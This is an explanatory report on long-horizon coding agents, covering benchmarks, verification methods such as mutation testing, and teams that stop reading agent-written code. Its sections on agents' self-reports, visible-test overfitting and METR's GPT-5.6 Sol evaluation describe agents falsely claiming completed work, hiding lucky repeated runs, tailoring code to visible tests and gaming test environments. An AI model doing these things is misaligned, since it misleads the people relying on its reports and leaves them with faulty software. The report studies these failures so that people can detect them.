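Cuadron and Gupta at Amazon ran the comparison that Multi-step SWE lacks. They divided the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The requests are smaller than Zeng and colleagues' steps, and the developers changed about 400 lines for each one. An agent starts each request in a new conversation, with the code it left after the previous request, and nobody tells it whether its work passed the hidden tests.

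Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.7% of chains, which means that the final code passed every test. The average for the ten models was 51%.

To find out why chains failed, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on different starting code. In one version, the project's developers had written all the existing code. In another, the agent had written the earlier changes, and the experimenters had made it retry until each one passed. The table compares the success rates with those in ordinary chains where one or more earlier requests were still failing.

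| Model | Developers' code | Agent's own code, all tests passing | One earlier request failing | Two failing | Three or more failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.1% | 92.8% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 81.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 94.0% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |

When the agents' own code worked, they did almost as well extending it as extending the developers' code. The average difference was one percentage point, and the largest for any model was 3.6. Unnoticed mistakes did much more harm. This is partly because the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, but even on the same requests, agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code with the mistake in it than on the developers' code.

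Small error rates add up over a long chain of requests. Agents made a new mistake on 3% to 6% of requests, and the rate didn't fall as the chain went on. At those rates, an agent has a 29% to 54% chance of completing 20 requests without a mistake (0.94²⁰ to 0.97²⁰), and the models actually did so in 28% to 56% of chains. For all but one model, the most common kind of failure was breaking something unrelated to the request.

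This agrees with the weak correlations in SlopCodeBench. Over 20 requests, undetected bugs seem to hurt an agent's later work much more than poor structure does. For the shop, the half-cent rounding bug would therefore be more urgent to fix than the second date function.

The experiment doesn't show what happens over a longer period. Many of the projects are small, and each chain begins with code that people had already organised, whereas agents in SlopCodeBench start with nothing. Code also counts as "working" if it passes the tests, but a flaw like the duplicate date function might not cause trouble until request 21 or request 200.

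### Months of changes to an existing project

People have already written most of the software that a team might hand to an agent. SWE-CI, from March 2026, has 100 tasks from 68 real Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project, and the agent has at most 20 rounds to get to a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead.

Two agents, usually running the same model, share the work. An "architect" runs the later version's tests on the current code, looks into the failures and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" then implements them, and the next round begins. Since the architect always works from the current code, a poor decision in the third round can cause extra work in the tenth.

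Chen and colleagues score the code *c* after each round by how far it has come. If *n*(*c*) is the number of tests it passes, *c*₀ the starting version and *c*\* the developers' later version, then:

*a*(*c*) = (*n*(*c*) − *n*(*c*₀)) / (*n*(*c*\*) − *n*(*c*₀)) if the code passes at least as many tests as at the start

*a*(*c*) = (*n*(*c*) − *n*(*c*₀)) / *n*(*c*₀) if it passes fewer

Suppose the old version passes 100 tests and the new one 200. An agent whose code passes 150 scores 0.5, and one whose code passes only 80 scores −0.2. The overall result, EvoScore, is a weighted average over all *N* rounds:

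EvoScore = Σ γ^*i* *a*(*c*ᵢ) / Σ γ^*i*, for *i* = 1 to *N*

When γ is greater than 1, later rounds count for more. Take one agent that scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and another that scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. With γ = 1, the steady agent wins by 0.60 to 0.57. With γ = 2, the slow starter wins by 0.71 to 0.60. This is meant to reward an agent that spends time on a good design early and benefits later. However, EvoScore only counts passing tests, so the second agent could win either because it had a better design or because it left the easy tests until the end.

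Chen and colleagues tested 18 models and found that newer models from the same company always scored higher than older ones. The models were weak at avoiding regressions. Most got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed earlier, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half.

That is less bad than it sounds, because even a model that broke nothing in 93% of rounds would have a regression in about three quarters of its tasks if every task took 20 rounds. On Cuadron and Gupta's chains, which also have 20 steps, Claude Opus 5.5 avoided regressions in 77% of attempts, and the weakest of the ten models did so in 57%. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that agents have become better at avoiding regressions since March.

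SWE-CI is also easier than real maintenance because the architect has the tests for a version of the software that the developers wrote months later, and these always show what is missing. The shop's developers have no such tests for next year's checkout. Chen and colleagues also chose periods in which a project's dependencies (the outside libraries it uses) stayed the same, so SWE-CI leaves out upgrades like those in Multi-step SWE.

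### One large change to a very large system

*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows what an agent faces when a codebase has grown for many years, though it doesn't test a chain of requests. It uses 100 proposals for major changes to 29 systems, including the programming language Python, the Java development kit and Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers. The systems average 2.4 million lines of code.

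An agent gets the proposal that the project's community wrote before the change. These proposals average about 5,000 words, and one of them proposes replacing the parser in Python's standard interpreter. Each proposal describes the purpose and broad design of the change, but not which parts of the system need to change. On average, a proposal mentions only 7.3% of the classes (units of code that group data with functions) that the developers ended up changing. The developers' own versions changed about 5,500 lines in 65 files.

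Peng and colleagues tried six models in five harnesses, which gave 28 working combinations. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model they tested, completed 14% of the tasks in Claude Code, at an average cost of $15. It passed 52.7% of the tests for new behaviour, so it often built a good part of what the proposal described. It also failed 27% of the tests that had passed before the change. One error that stops a program from building can fail all of its tests at once, so this figure doesn't mean that a typical change broke a quarter of the system. Claude Opus 5 dates from July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

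Agents failed most often because they changed some of the necessary modules and missed others. Depending on the model and harness, they edited only 37% to 65% of the existing files that the developers had edited. A different design could involve different files, but these solutions also failed the tests. The agents missed modules even though they spent 60% of their steps before a first solution looking for the right places to edit.

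To see how much this search hindered the agents, Peng and colleagues gave three of them a list of the files in the developers' solution and a description of its interfaces (the functions and data formats that connect its parts).

| Agent | Tasks completed with the proposal only | With files and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
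| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

With this help, a weak model did better than the strongest one did without it. Claude Opus 5 still failed two thirds of the tasks, so finding the right places is only part of the problem.

The list came from the finished solution, which nobody has before the work begins, so a maintainer's notes would probably help less. But some of that knowledge takes little effort to pass on. If the shop needs a new date format, and a developer remembers that the order page and the invoice page each have a date function, the developer can name both in the request so the agent doesn't have to find the second one itself.

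## Judging whether the work is really done

In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, unnoticed mistakes damaged an agent's later work much more than messy code did. Suppose the online shop's agent builds the returns system over the weekend and reports on Monday that everything works. The shop can check this in several ways, listed here roughly from cheapest and weakest to most expensive and strongest.

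| Check | For the returns system | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | Read a one-page summary | Anything the agent overlooked, skipped or misdescribed |
| Tests the agent wrote | Run them again | Requirements the agent misunderstood, since its tests repeat the misunderstanding |
| Tests the agent could see | Run the 400 example cases | Cases unlike the examples |
| Held-out tests | Run the 200 cases the agent never saw | Situations that nobody wrote a case for, and poorly organised code |
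| Mutation testing | Plant faults in the code and see whether the tests notice | Features that are missing altogether |
| Review by someone who knows the project | A developer uses the software and reads the code | Whatever the reviewer doesn't think of or has no time for |

The order isn't strict. Mutation testing evaluates the tests, not the software, so it is only useful with one of the other checks. A reviewer who only reads the code may miss a crash that running the program would reveal in a minute.

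### What agents report about their own work

Agents sometimes report work they haven't done. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text documents, then compared each final report with the log of the run. In two thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.

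Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. In runs with misleading reports, agents missed these defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. When agents could pass work to subagents, they covered more of the files, but their reports were still misleading.

This kind of false claim is easy to catch, because the log shows which files the agent opened and a short script can compare them with the list it was given. A report that misleads by leaving things out is harder to catch. InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, gives an agent a whole research project, inventing a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Owen and Bye report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading models of mid-2026, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch AI compared their results with the improvement in a recent paper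 by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved no improvement, and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the researchers' gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. If a useless method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will, on average, be about 1.5 points above the mean. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them, although the transcripts show that both had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Both also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully,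 which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training, so their scores aren't comparable. Their accounts of their work had similar gaps, though. GPT-6 Astra adapted part of the published method without saying so, and Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation when it contributed little to the score.

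Most software tests give the same result every time, so an agent working on the shop's code has fewer chances to pick a lucky one. But it could still do so if the developer asks for a faster checkout, because loading times vary. The developer should then ask how many measurements the agent made, or repeat them.

### Passing the tests the agent can see

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) examined how well an agent's success on visible examples predicts how well it does the rest of its work. The benchmark has 25 tasks in which coding agents build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. The coding agent starts from nothing in ten tasks, adds features to an existing product in another ten, and tries to raise a working agent's benchmark score in the last five.

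For the first 20 tasks, the coding agent gets a full written requirement and two example cases, and it can submit versions of its work for feedback on the examples. Wang and colleagues then freeze the result and run it on six held-out cases, which also cover parts of the requirement the examples leave out. A language model grades what the program did against a checklist based on the requirement. The main comparison used five models, none newer than mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

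The best average score on held-out cases was 19.1 out of 100 for new agents and 31.6 for added features. Scores on the visible cases were often far higher.

| Work | On visible cases | On held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new agents with the best visible scores | at least 90 | 9.9 on average |
| One set of added features, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 28.3 |
| Average gain on an existing benchmark | 13.1 points | 1.8 points |

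Part of the gap in the first two rows comes from the design, since two examples can't cover a long requirement. In the third row, both sets of cases came from the same pool, so the agent had seen typical ones. That drop must come from chance or from overfitting, which means tailoring a solution so closely to known cases that it fails on others. Chance explains some of it because the benchmark keeps the version with the best visible score. But Wang and colleagues also found code tailored to the visible cases in 14 of these 25 runs. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro added special instructions for the kinds of task it had seen, and its score rose 59.4 points on the visible cases but fell 15.1 on the held-out ones.

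In 58% of the held-out runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the new agent failed a basic validity check, nearly always because it crashed or ran out of time. Reviewing the source code without running it didn't reveal these failures. A language model that did so gave nearly the same average code score to programs that scored zero on the held-out cases (44.2) as to the others (45.8), leaving out the weakest model. Some failures were also silent. One documentation agent passed every basic check and declared its run complete, but left four of its five required kinds of output empty.

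Wang and colleagues compared 61 of the coding agents' final reports with records of the agents' work. Nine reports, or 15%, claimed that work was complete when the records showed otherwise. None of the reports that admitted partial failure conflicted with the records. Most reports made no false claim of completion, yet most of the software was poor. An agent can truthfully report that both examples work even if the program fails on nearly everything else. The shop's developer has good reason to believe an agent that admits a feature is unfinished, but should check one that reports success.

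Extra tests helped only up to a point. In a smaller experiment with three runs per setting, going from no examples to two raised the held-out score by 34 points for an agent that translates PDFs and by 29 for one that makes presentations. Two more examples did not raise either score further. When the coding agent was asked to write its own extra cases and run the whole program, the PDF score rose from 39.2 to 48.9, a difference within the normal variation between runs, and the presentation score stayed about the same.

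AgentSWE is harder than much ordinary programming because the programs the agents build depend on a language model whose answers vary. The agents also had only two examples, far fewer than the visible tests on MirrorCode, where agents did much better. With 400 real cases as examples, the shop's agent would have much more information, at least for calculating refunds.

The 200 held-out cases would expose a program that only works on the examples, but passing all of them wouldn't prove that the program is correct. Software that gets 1.5% of refunds wrong still has about a 5% chance of passing 200 independent cases (0.985²⁰⁰). The cases also come from last year, so they can't test a kind of refund the shop has just introduced.

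Held-out tests become less useful as the agent gets feedback from them. If the agent fails 12 cases and the developer shows them to it, those cases become visible examples. Reporting only the number of failures reveals less, but after 30 rounds the agent may still have adapted to the tests. The developer could keep 50 of the held-out cases for a single final check.

### Planting faults to test the tests

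Passing a set of tests means little if broken software would pass them too. Mutation testing measures how well tests catch faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as a plus changed to a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise it survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

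Suppose the shop refunds the price of an item if the customer returns it within 30 days, and adds €5 for postage if the item cost €50 or more:

```
def refund(price, days):
    if days > 30:
        return 0
    if price >= 50:
        return price + 5
    return price
```

The agent writes three tests. A €20 item returned after 10 days should give €20, an €80 item after 10 days should give €85, and a €20 item after 45 days should give nothing. All three pass, and together they run every line of the function, so a standard coverage report would show 100%. A tool then creates five mutants.

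| Original | Mutant | Test that fails |
|---|---|---|
| `days > 30` | `days >= 30` | none |
| `return 0` | `return price` | €20 after 45 days |
| `price >= 50` | `price > 50` | none |
| `price + 5` | `price - 5` | €80 after 10 days |
| final `return price` | `return 0` | €20 after 10 days |

The tests kill three of the five mutants, a score of 60%. The other two survive because no test covers a return on day 30 or an item that costs exactly €50. The agent could have got either limit wrong without failing a test. Adding a test for each limit kills both mutants.

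Some mutants can't be killed. Changing `days > 30` to `days >= 31` makes no difference when days are whole numbers, so somebody may have to check whether a surviving mutant matters. Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing. If a program has 10,000 mutants and its tests take 30 seconds, running the tests on every mutant takes about 83 hours on one machine. Gorinova and colleagues use mutation testing in their own harness, but they group it with the slower checks, which take minutes to hours, rather than the quick ones that run during each change.

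A perfect mutation score doesn't mean the software is right. If the agent forgot that customers can't return sale items, there is no code for that rule and so nothing to mutate. If it counted the 30 days from the order date when the shop meant the delivery date, its tests would probably contain the same error. An agent could even copy its own program's outputs into the tests as the correct answers, and kill nearly every mutant without catching any of the program's existing mistakes. The score is more informative when the correct answers come from another source, such as the refunds staff recorded last year.

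Gorman (2026), a software trainer, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* that long unattended runs seem to succeed because nobody notices the failures, which mutation testing usually exposes. Gorman gives no data and goes too far in saying that Cursor's browser and Anthropic's C compiler didn't work, since the browser displayed real websites and the compiler could build Linux. But Cuadron and Gupta did measure one problem Gorman describes, in which agents fail at a task without detecting the failure and then build on the result.

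### When agents game the tests

All of these checks become less reliable if the agent games the tests, that is, raises its score without doing the task as intended. When METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found more gaming than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard harness. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited.

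METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and this time the result depended heavily on that choice. The last column shows the result of METR's formula for a task that takes a person 40 hours, assuming success falls with task length about as steeply as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*b* = 1).

| Attempts that gamed the tests | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Chance on a 40-hour task |
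|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 22% |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 64% |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | over 87% |

Each choice has a problem. An agent that games a test might have been able to do the task properly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the agent. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It thought the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, by METR's usual rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is several months older.

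Counting these attempts as failures makes the most sense for someone who wants working software. But METR could do so only because it had looked for gaming. A team that saw only the test results would have counted every undetected case as a success, and could have concluded that the agent was ready for projects lasting several weeks.

METR was not fully independent in this evaluation. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after their review, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked any that relied on confidential information. OpenAI itself acknowledged in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, according to R&D World.

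OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, describing it as its best-aligned model and as more likely to respect limits that users set or that the situation implies. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and the comparison it cites used tasks in which a model operates a computer, so the result may not carry over to long programming projects. In its report, METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to catch it. If a later model misbehaves much less, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection, and people can't tell which from test results alone.

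As on MirrorCode, the shop can score the agent's code in a separate environment and keep the held-out cases and the scoring script where the agent can't access them. METR thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models game tests, so the shop can also state plainly which shortcuts are not acceptable.

### Passing tests and being accepted

Even honest test results can overstate how much of an agent's work a project would accept. In 2025, METR found that agents do worse when people judge the whole result. In a 2026 METR study by Whitfill and colleagues, project maintainers judged patches (sets of changes) that had already passed SWE-Bench's tests. Many of those patches would not have been merged under ordinary review, according to Gorinova and colleagues. Both studies used models older than the current ones, and those in the 2025 study are now at least a year old.

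Some of those patches may have been wrong. Gorinova and colleagues cite an analysis of patches that had passed SWE-Bench's tests, in which 7.8% failed other tests written by the projects' developers. In another comparison, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' solution. Different behaviour isn't always a mistake, because a request can often be met in more than one way, but somebody has to decide in each case whether the difference matters.

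Other patches work but don't fit the project, like the shop's export button with its second date function. Gorinova and colleagues propose turning objections to these patches into rules that any acceptable solution should satisfy, such as reusing existing functions and following the project's conventions. A program can check some of these rules. But it can only find problems that someone has already thought of, while a person who knows the project can also notice new ones.

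### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

None of the six models in Hong's November 2026 trial, including the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Epoch AI published an earlier round in October, with slightly older models. Epoch AI used 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against criteria they would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

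Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. They may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones, so this score doesn't mean they could do two thirds of the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it, and a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or learning from examples. They suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, with many examples to follow, it produced a chart cluttered with information.

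GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment. It set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, even though its own setup had caused them.

The 65% average covers tasks that were still difficult for AI, not everything Epoch AI's staff do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

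These tasks most resemble the parts of a software project for which nobody can write an exact test, such as making the checkout less confusing or matching the style of the existing pages. An agent with a precise specification and good tests would probably do better than the 65% average, since coding was among the models' strengths. Most of the tasks don't produce code that someone will have to extend, so the trial doesn't test for regressions or maintainability.

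An agent working on the shop could make the same mistake as GPT-6 Astra. If it tests the returns system with too short a time limit, it might conclude that 22% of refunds fail and blame the payment provider. It might then spend the night building a workaround for a fault that doesn't exist, and every test of the workaround could pass. A developer who knows that the provider often takes ten seconds to reply would probably see the mistake at once.

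## Choosing how much of the code people still read

A developer who knows the shop's payment provider can catch a mistake that every automatic check misses, but only by reading the code. Agents produce more code than people have time to read. *We Have a Code Review Problem* (Bejar, 2026) describes a developer at the software consultancy WyeWorks who is under pressure to review a pull request with more than 40,000 lines of changes. At an assumed pace of 400 lines an hour, reading it once would take more than 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks.

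Some teams have responded by not reading the code at all. They run what developers call a "lights-off" or "dark" software factory, which PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* defines as one where agents write all the code and people read none of it. The name comes from car plants that run in the dark because nobody works in them.

### HumanLayer's experiment

In the conference talk *Harness Engineering is not Enough* (Horthy, 2026), Dexter Horthy says that HumanLayer, the company he founded, went "full lights off" in July 2025. HumanLayer makes tools for programming with agents, and its product at the time was an open-source program for running several Claude sessions in parallel. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*, the experiment lasted three or four months, and the team deliberately left questionable code in place to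 see whether the agents could recover from it.

The same article describes the factory as lightly supervised, which isn't quite "full lights off". In Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, a podcast interview from mid-2026, Horthy recalls an earlier rule of reading the plans but not the code, so people probably still had some say in the design. But a team that wanted clean code would have fixed some of the mess as it went, and its codebase might have lasted longer.

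The approach looked promising at first. On 29 August 2025, Horthy wrote in the post *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (Dex, 2025) that developers could already "get really far with today's models" in complex codebases.

Horthy now thinks that agents begin to struggle after three to six months. At some point a bug appears that the agent can't fix, however good the prompt, and a person has to search through code that nobody has read for months while the site is down and users are angry. In the talk, Horthy describes this part as happening to "you", so it is unclear how much of it comes from a particular outage at HumanLayer.

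By the end, the codebase had grown to 30,000 to 40,000 lines. It had four processes that exchanged messages through several channels, and what Horthy calls an "insanely complicated state machine", the component that tracks what stage everything is at. In November and December the team decided that starting again would be easier than fixing everything that was wrong, so it archived the code and rebuilt the product.

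That is a small codebase for these projects. In Choi's experiment, an agent wrote about 30,000 lines in 25 hours. When agents can write code this quickly, a team may rebuild even if it could have repaired the old version, so the decision is weaker evidence that the code was beyond repair than it would have been when people typed every line. The company's larger loss was probably the months of work on a product it then discarded.

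HumanLayer still uses agents to write its code, but people now do much more before the agent starts. If the online shop worked this way, it might add store credit as follows.

| Stage | What people settle | For store credit |
|---|---|---|
| Product review | The problem, mock-ups of the screens, a way to measure success | Customers can take credit instead of a refund, and the shop counts how many do |
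| System architecture | Data models and the connections between parts | Where the balance is stored, and how the checkout reads it |
| Program design | Types, functions and which functions call which | A single function changes a balance, and both returns and the checkout call it |
| Code | Whether the result is acceptable | The agent writes it and a developer reviews it |

Horthy thinks most teams skip the program design stage because they assume a model will write good code once the architecture is right. In the shop, a developer could prevent a second date function at this stage. Horthy aims to spend about ten minutes on each stage and have an 80% chance of getting it right, because a perfect plan takes as long as writing the code. Small changes still go straight to the agent.

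The talk also attributes the failure to how companies train coding models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely. The score usually depends on whether the tests pass, which takes minutes to check. The problems caused by a bad design may take months or years to appear, so they don't affect the score.

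Horthy doesn't think newer models have solved this. In the Heavybit interview, Horthy predicts that GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable would produce a "ball of spaghetti" if given five features a day to build for six weeks. Horthy also asked Fable to clean up 5,000 lines of HumanLayer's ugliest interface code, with specific instructions, but the new patterns it introduced made the code worse. Neither the prediction nor the anecdote is strong evidence. When HumanLayer ran the newer models on six SlopCodeBench problems, Fable and OpenAI's Sol each passed 10 of 30 checkpoints, but the Agentic AI Foundation notes that Horthy doesn't consider such a small test conclusive.

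Horthy also claims that agents imitate the code around them, so each sloppy pattern makes the next one more likely. Cuadron and Gupta's experiments give this little support over 20 requests, since agents extended their own working code almost as well as code written by people. But HumanLayer's experiment ran much longer, and the team left known problems in place.

HumanLayer sells an editor and a cloud platform for engineers who supervise agents on difficult codebases, so it benefits if customers believe that agents need supervision. But Horthy had to admit that the company's earlier advice was wrong, which makes his account more credible. At the end of the interview, he joked about returning in three months to say the new view was wrong too.

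### Two weeks of watching every change

*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a log from early 2026 on a New York University website, describes nearly the opposite arrangement. The author, an academic, worked with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for at least 15 hours a day. The project was a Python program that analyses code in a specialised programming language without running it.

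The author wrote detailed instructions for each module, including a list of things to avoid, but the agents often didn't read the file or lost track of it later. They also duplicated existing functions. The author warns that a project can reach 2,000 lines before anyone realises that most of them repeat what existing code does.

The worst problem was that the agents kept patching symptoms. They used regular expressions to decide whether a word was a variable, a theorem or a definition, which regular expressions can't do reliably. When this failed, they added more rules of thumb, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. The author eventually began stopping the agent whenever a regular expression appeared. When told to remove them all, the agent left some in and reported that they were gone.

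Someone checking only the results could easily have missed this, because such rules work on the examples at hand. Even close supervision was difficult, since some regular expressions were appropriate and the author had to judge each one. The agents did much better once the author outlined a more general solution, which they could implement efficiently. They also ran many useful tests but didn't save them unless told to, so a later change could bring back an old bug without anyone noticing.

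The author estimates that the coding would have taken about a month without agents. But two weeks at 15 hours a day is 210 hours, more than an ordinary working month, so the agents saved a lot of work only if that month would have been equally intense. The models were also several generations older than those of late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 might need less correction, though Anthropic's own guide still mentions duplicated code.

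### Teams that report success

StrongDM, a company whose software controls access to servers and databases, published its method in February 2026. Its AI team writes specifications and scenarios, and agents write and test code until it meets them. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, had seen a demonstration and regarded the result as serious software. The team's rules, which AI Engineer (2026) reproduces among Horthy's conference slides, forbid people to write or review code. They also suggest spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. Over 250 working days that would be $250,000 per engineer, so replacing some of the reading with computing would cost about as much as another well-paid developer.

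Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer, reports leaving agents to work overnight and argues that human code review is coming to an end. *The Shape of Things to Come* (Yegge, 2026), an essay from August, describes using Claude Fable 5 to develop Wyvern, an online game that Yegge began in 1996 and had been waiting for a model capable of helping with. The agents run in a harness that Yegge built for this one project after giving up on harnesses that other people could reuse.

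Yegge's previous harness, Gas Town, worked "brilliantly" up to Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 kept finding small things to improve in Gas Town itself and never got to the real work. A method that works without review can therefore stop working when the model changes, even if the new model scores higher on most benchmarks. Yegge also charges companies six-figure fees to teach these techniques, and he expects the game to succeed next year. His essay is therefore better evidence that an expert can work this way than that the game's code will last.

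Some accounts of software factories describe a good deal of preparation by people. *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory* (Cate, 2026) describes Cate's work on the systems of Twill, a hiring marketplace that had outgrown the tools behind its first version. Before the main migration, the company's only full-time engineer worked until April to make the old system stable enough for the business to depend on. Cate, an experienced engineering manager, also wrote a migration plan. If a project like this succeeds, the agents may be only part of the reason.

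PostHog, which sells tools for analysing how people use software, is more cautious. Agents write about 70% of its pull requests, and people skim at least 80% of those. So at most about 14% of all its pull requests are written by agents and never seen by a person, although skimming may not catch much. PostHog agrees with Horthy that tests don't reward good design, but thinks agents could make better design decisions if they knew how customers used the product and what they complained about, which is information PostHog's own tools supply.

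These accounts show that capable people have built working software without reading most of the code, but not how often this succeeds. Suppose 100 teams try it and 10 succeed. If half of the successful teams write about it but only one in twenty of the others do, readers will see about five success stories and four or five failures, although nine out of ten attempts failed. Teams may be even less likely to write about embarrassing failures.

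The accounts also don't compare the same project with and without engineers reading the code. StrongDM might have built better software if its engineers had read the risky parts, or reading them might only have slowed the work. When a team is judged matters too, because HumanLayer would have counted as a success in August 2025. A team that stopped reading its code with a new model in November 2026 hasn't yet reached the three to six months after which Horthy expects trouble.

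Gorman, who doubts the success stories altogether, adds that people may be steering agents without realising it, just as Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was following its owner's unconscious cues. A developer who restarts a failed run with a slightly better prompt might still remember the agent as having worked alone.

### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

Field data can include projects whose developers never write about them. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers identified these projects by the configuration files that Cursor users add to their code. They compared them with 1,380 projects that had no such files, matched on programming language, age and recent activity.

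The study uses difference-in-differences. Suppose a project added 1,000 lines a month before it adopted Cursor and 1,500 afterwards, while a similar project without Cursor went from 1,000 to 1,200. Monthly additions rose by 500 lines in the first project and 200 in the second, so the method attributes the other 300 to Cursor. This is valid only if additions would have risen by the same amount in both projects without Cursor. He and colleagues checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes the assumption plausible but can't prove it.

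The actual calculation uses all the projects at once. A statistical model predicts what each project would have done without Cursor, based on its usual level, the general trend that month and things like its size and number of contributors. If *Y* is the actual result and *Ŷ*(0) the prediction, then:

Effect of Cursor = average of (*Y* − *Ŷ*(0)) over all months after adoption

The researchers took logarithms first, so the estimated effect of 0.348 on complexity means an increase of *e*^0.348 − 1, or 41.6%.

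| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not statistically significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Warnings from automatic code analysis | +30.3% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not statistically significant) |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months, a change that the average for lines added does not show. The increases in warnings and complexity persisted.

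Much of this happened because the projects had more code. After He and colleagues adjusted for codebase size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. (They measured cognitive complexity, an estimate of how hard code is to understand, so the figures aren't comparable with those for cyclomatic complexity.) An unusually large program takes more work to review and maintain, even if each line is no worse than before.

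More complex projects later added fewer lines, but complexity probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. In the study's model, complexity would have to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the gain from Cursor. Many developers may have become frustrated and stopped using it. Projects remained faster in months when people were still editing their Cursor configuration.

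The study doesn't measure how carefully people read the code. A project that adopted Cursor might have reviewed every change or none. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so many may have had hardly anyone available to review another person's work. The study suggests that companies with compulsory review might avoid some of the decline, but it had no data to test this. The comparison projects may have used other AI tools too, and the agents of 2024 and early 2025 were far weaker than today's.

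Horthy cites newer figures from Faros AI, which found that incidents and bugs per developer had risen since teams adopted coding agents, and that teams were merging many pull requests without review. Reading less of the code may explain the rise in failures, but the teams were also producing more code and using new tools, either of which could cause more incidents even with perfect review.

None of these accounts or studies isolates the effect of reading less of the code. To do that, a company could randomly assign similar agent-written changes to human review or no review and follow both groups for a year. It would need to count the bugs that reached users and measure how long later changes took. Fewer bugs in one group during the first month wouldn't settle the question, because maintainability is harder to observe.

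### When unread code is already live

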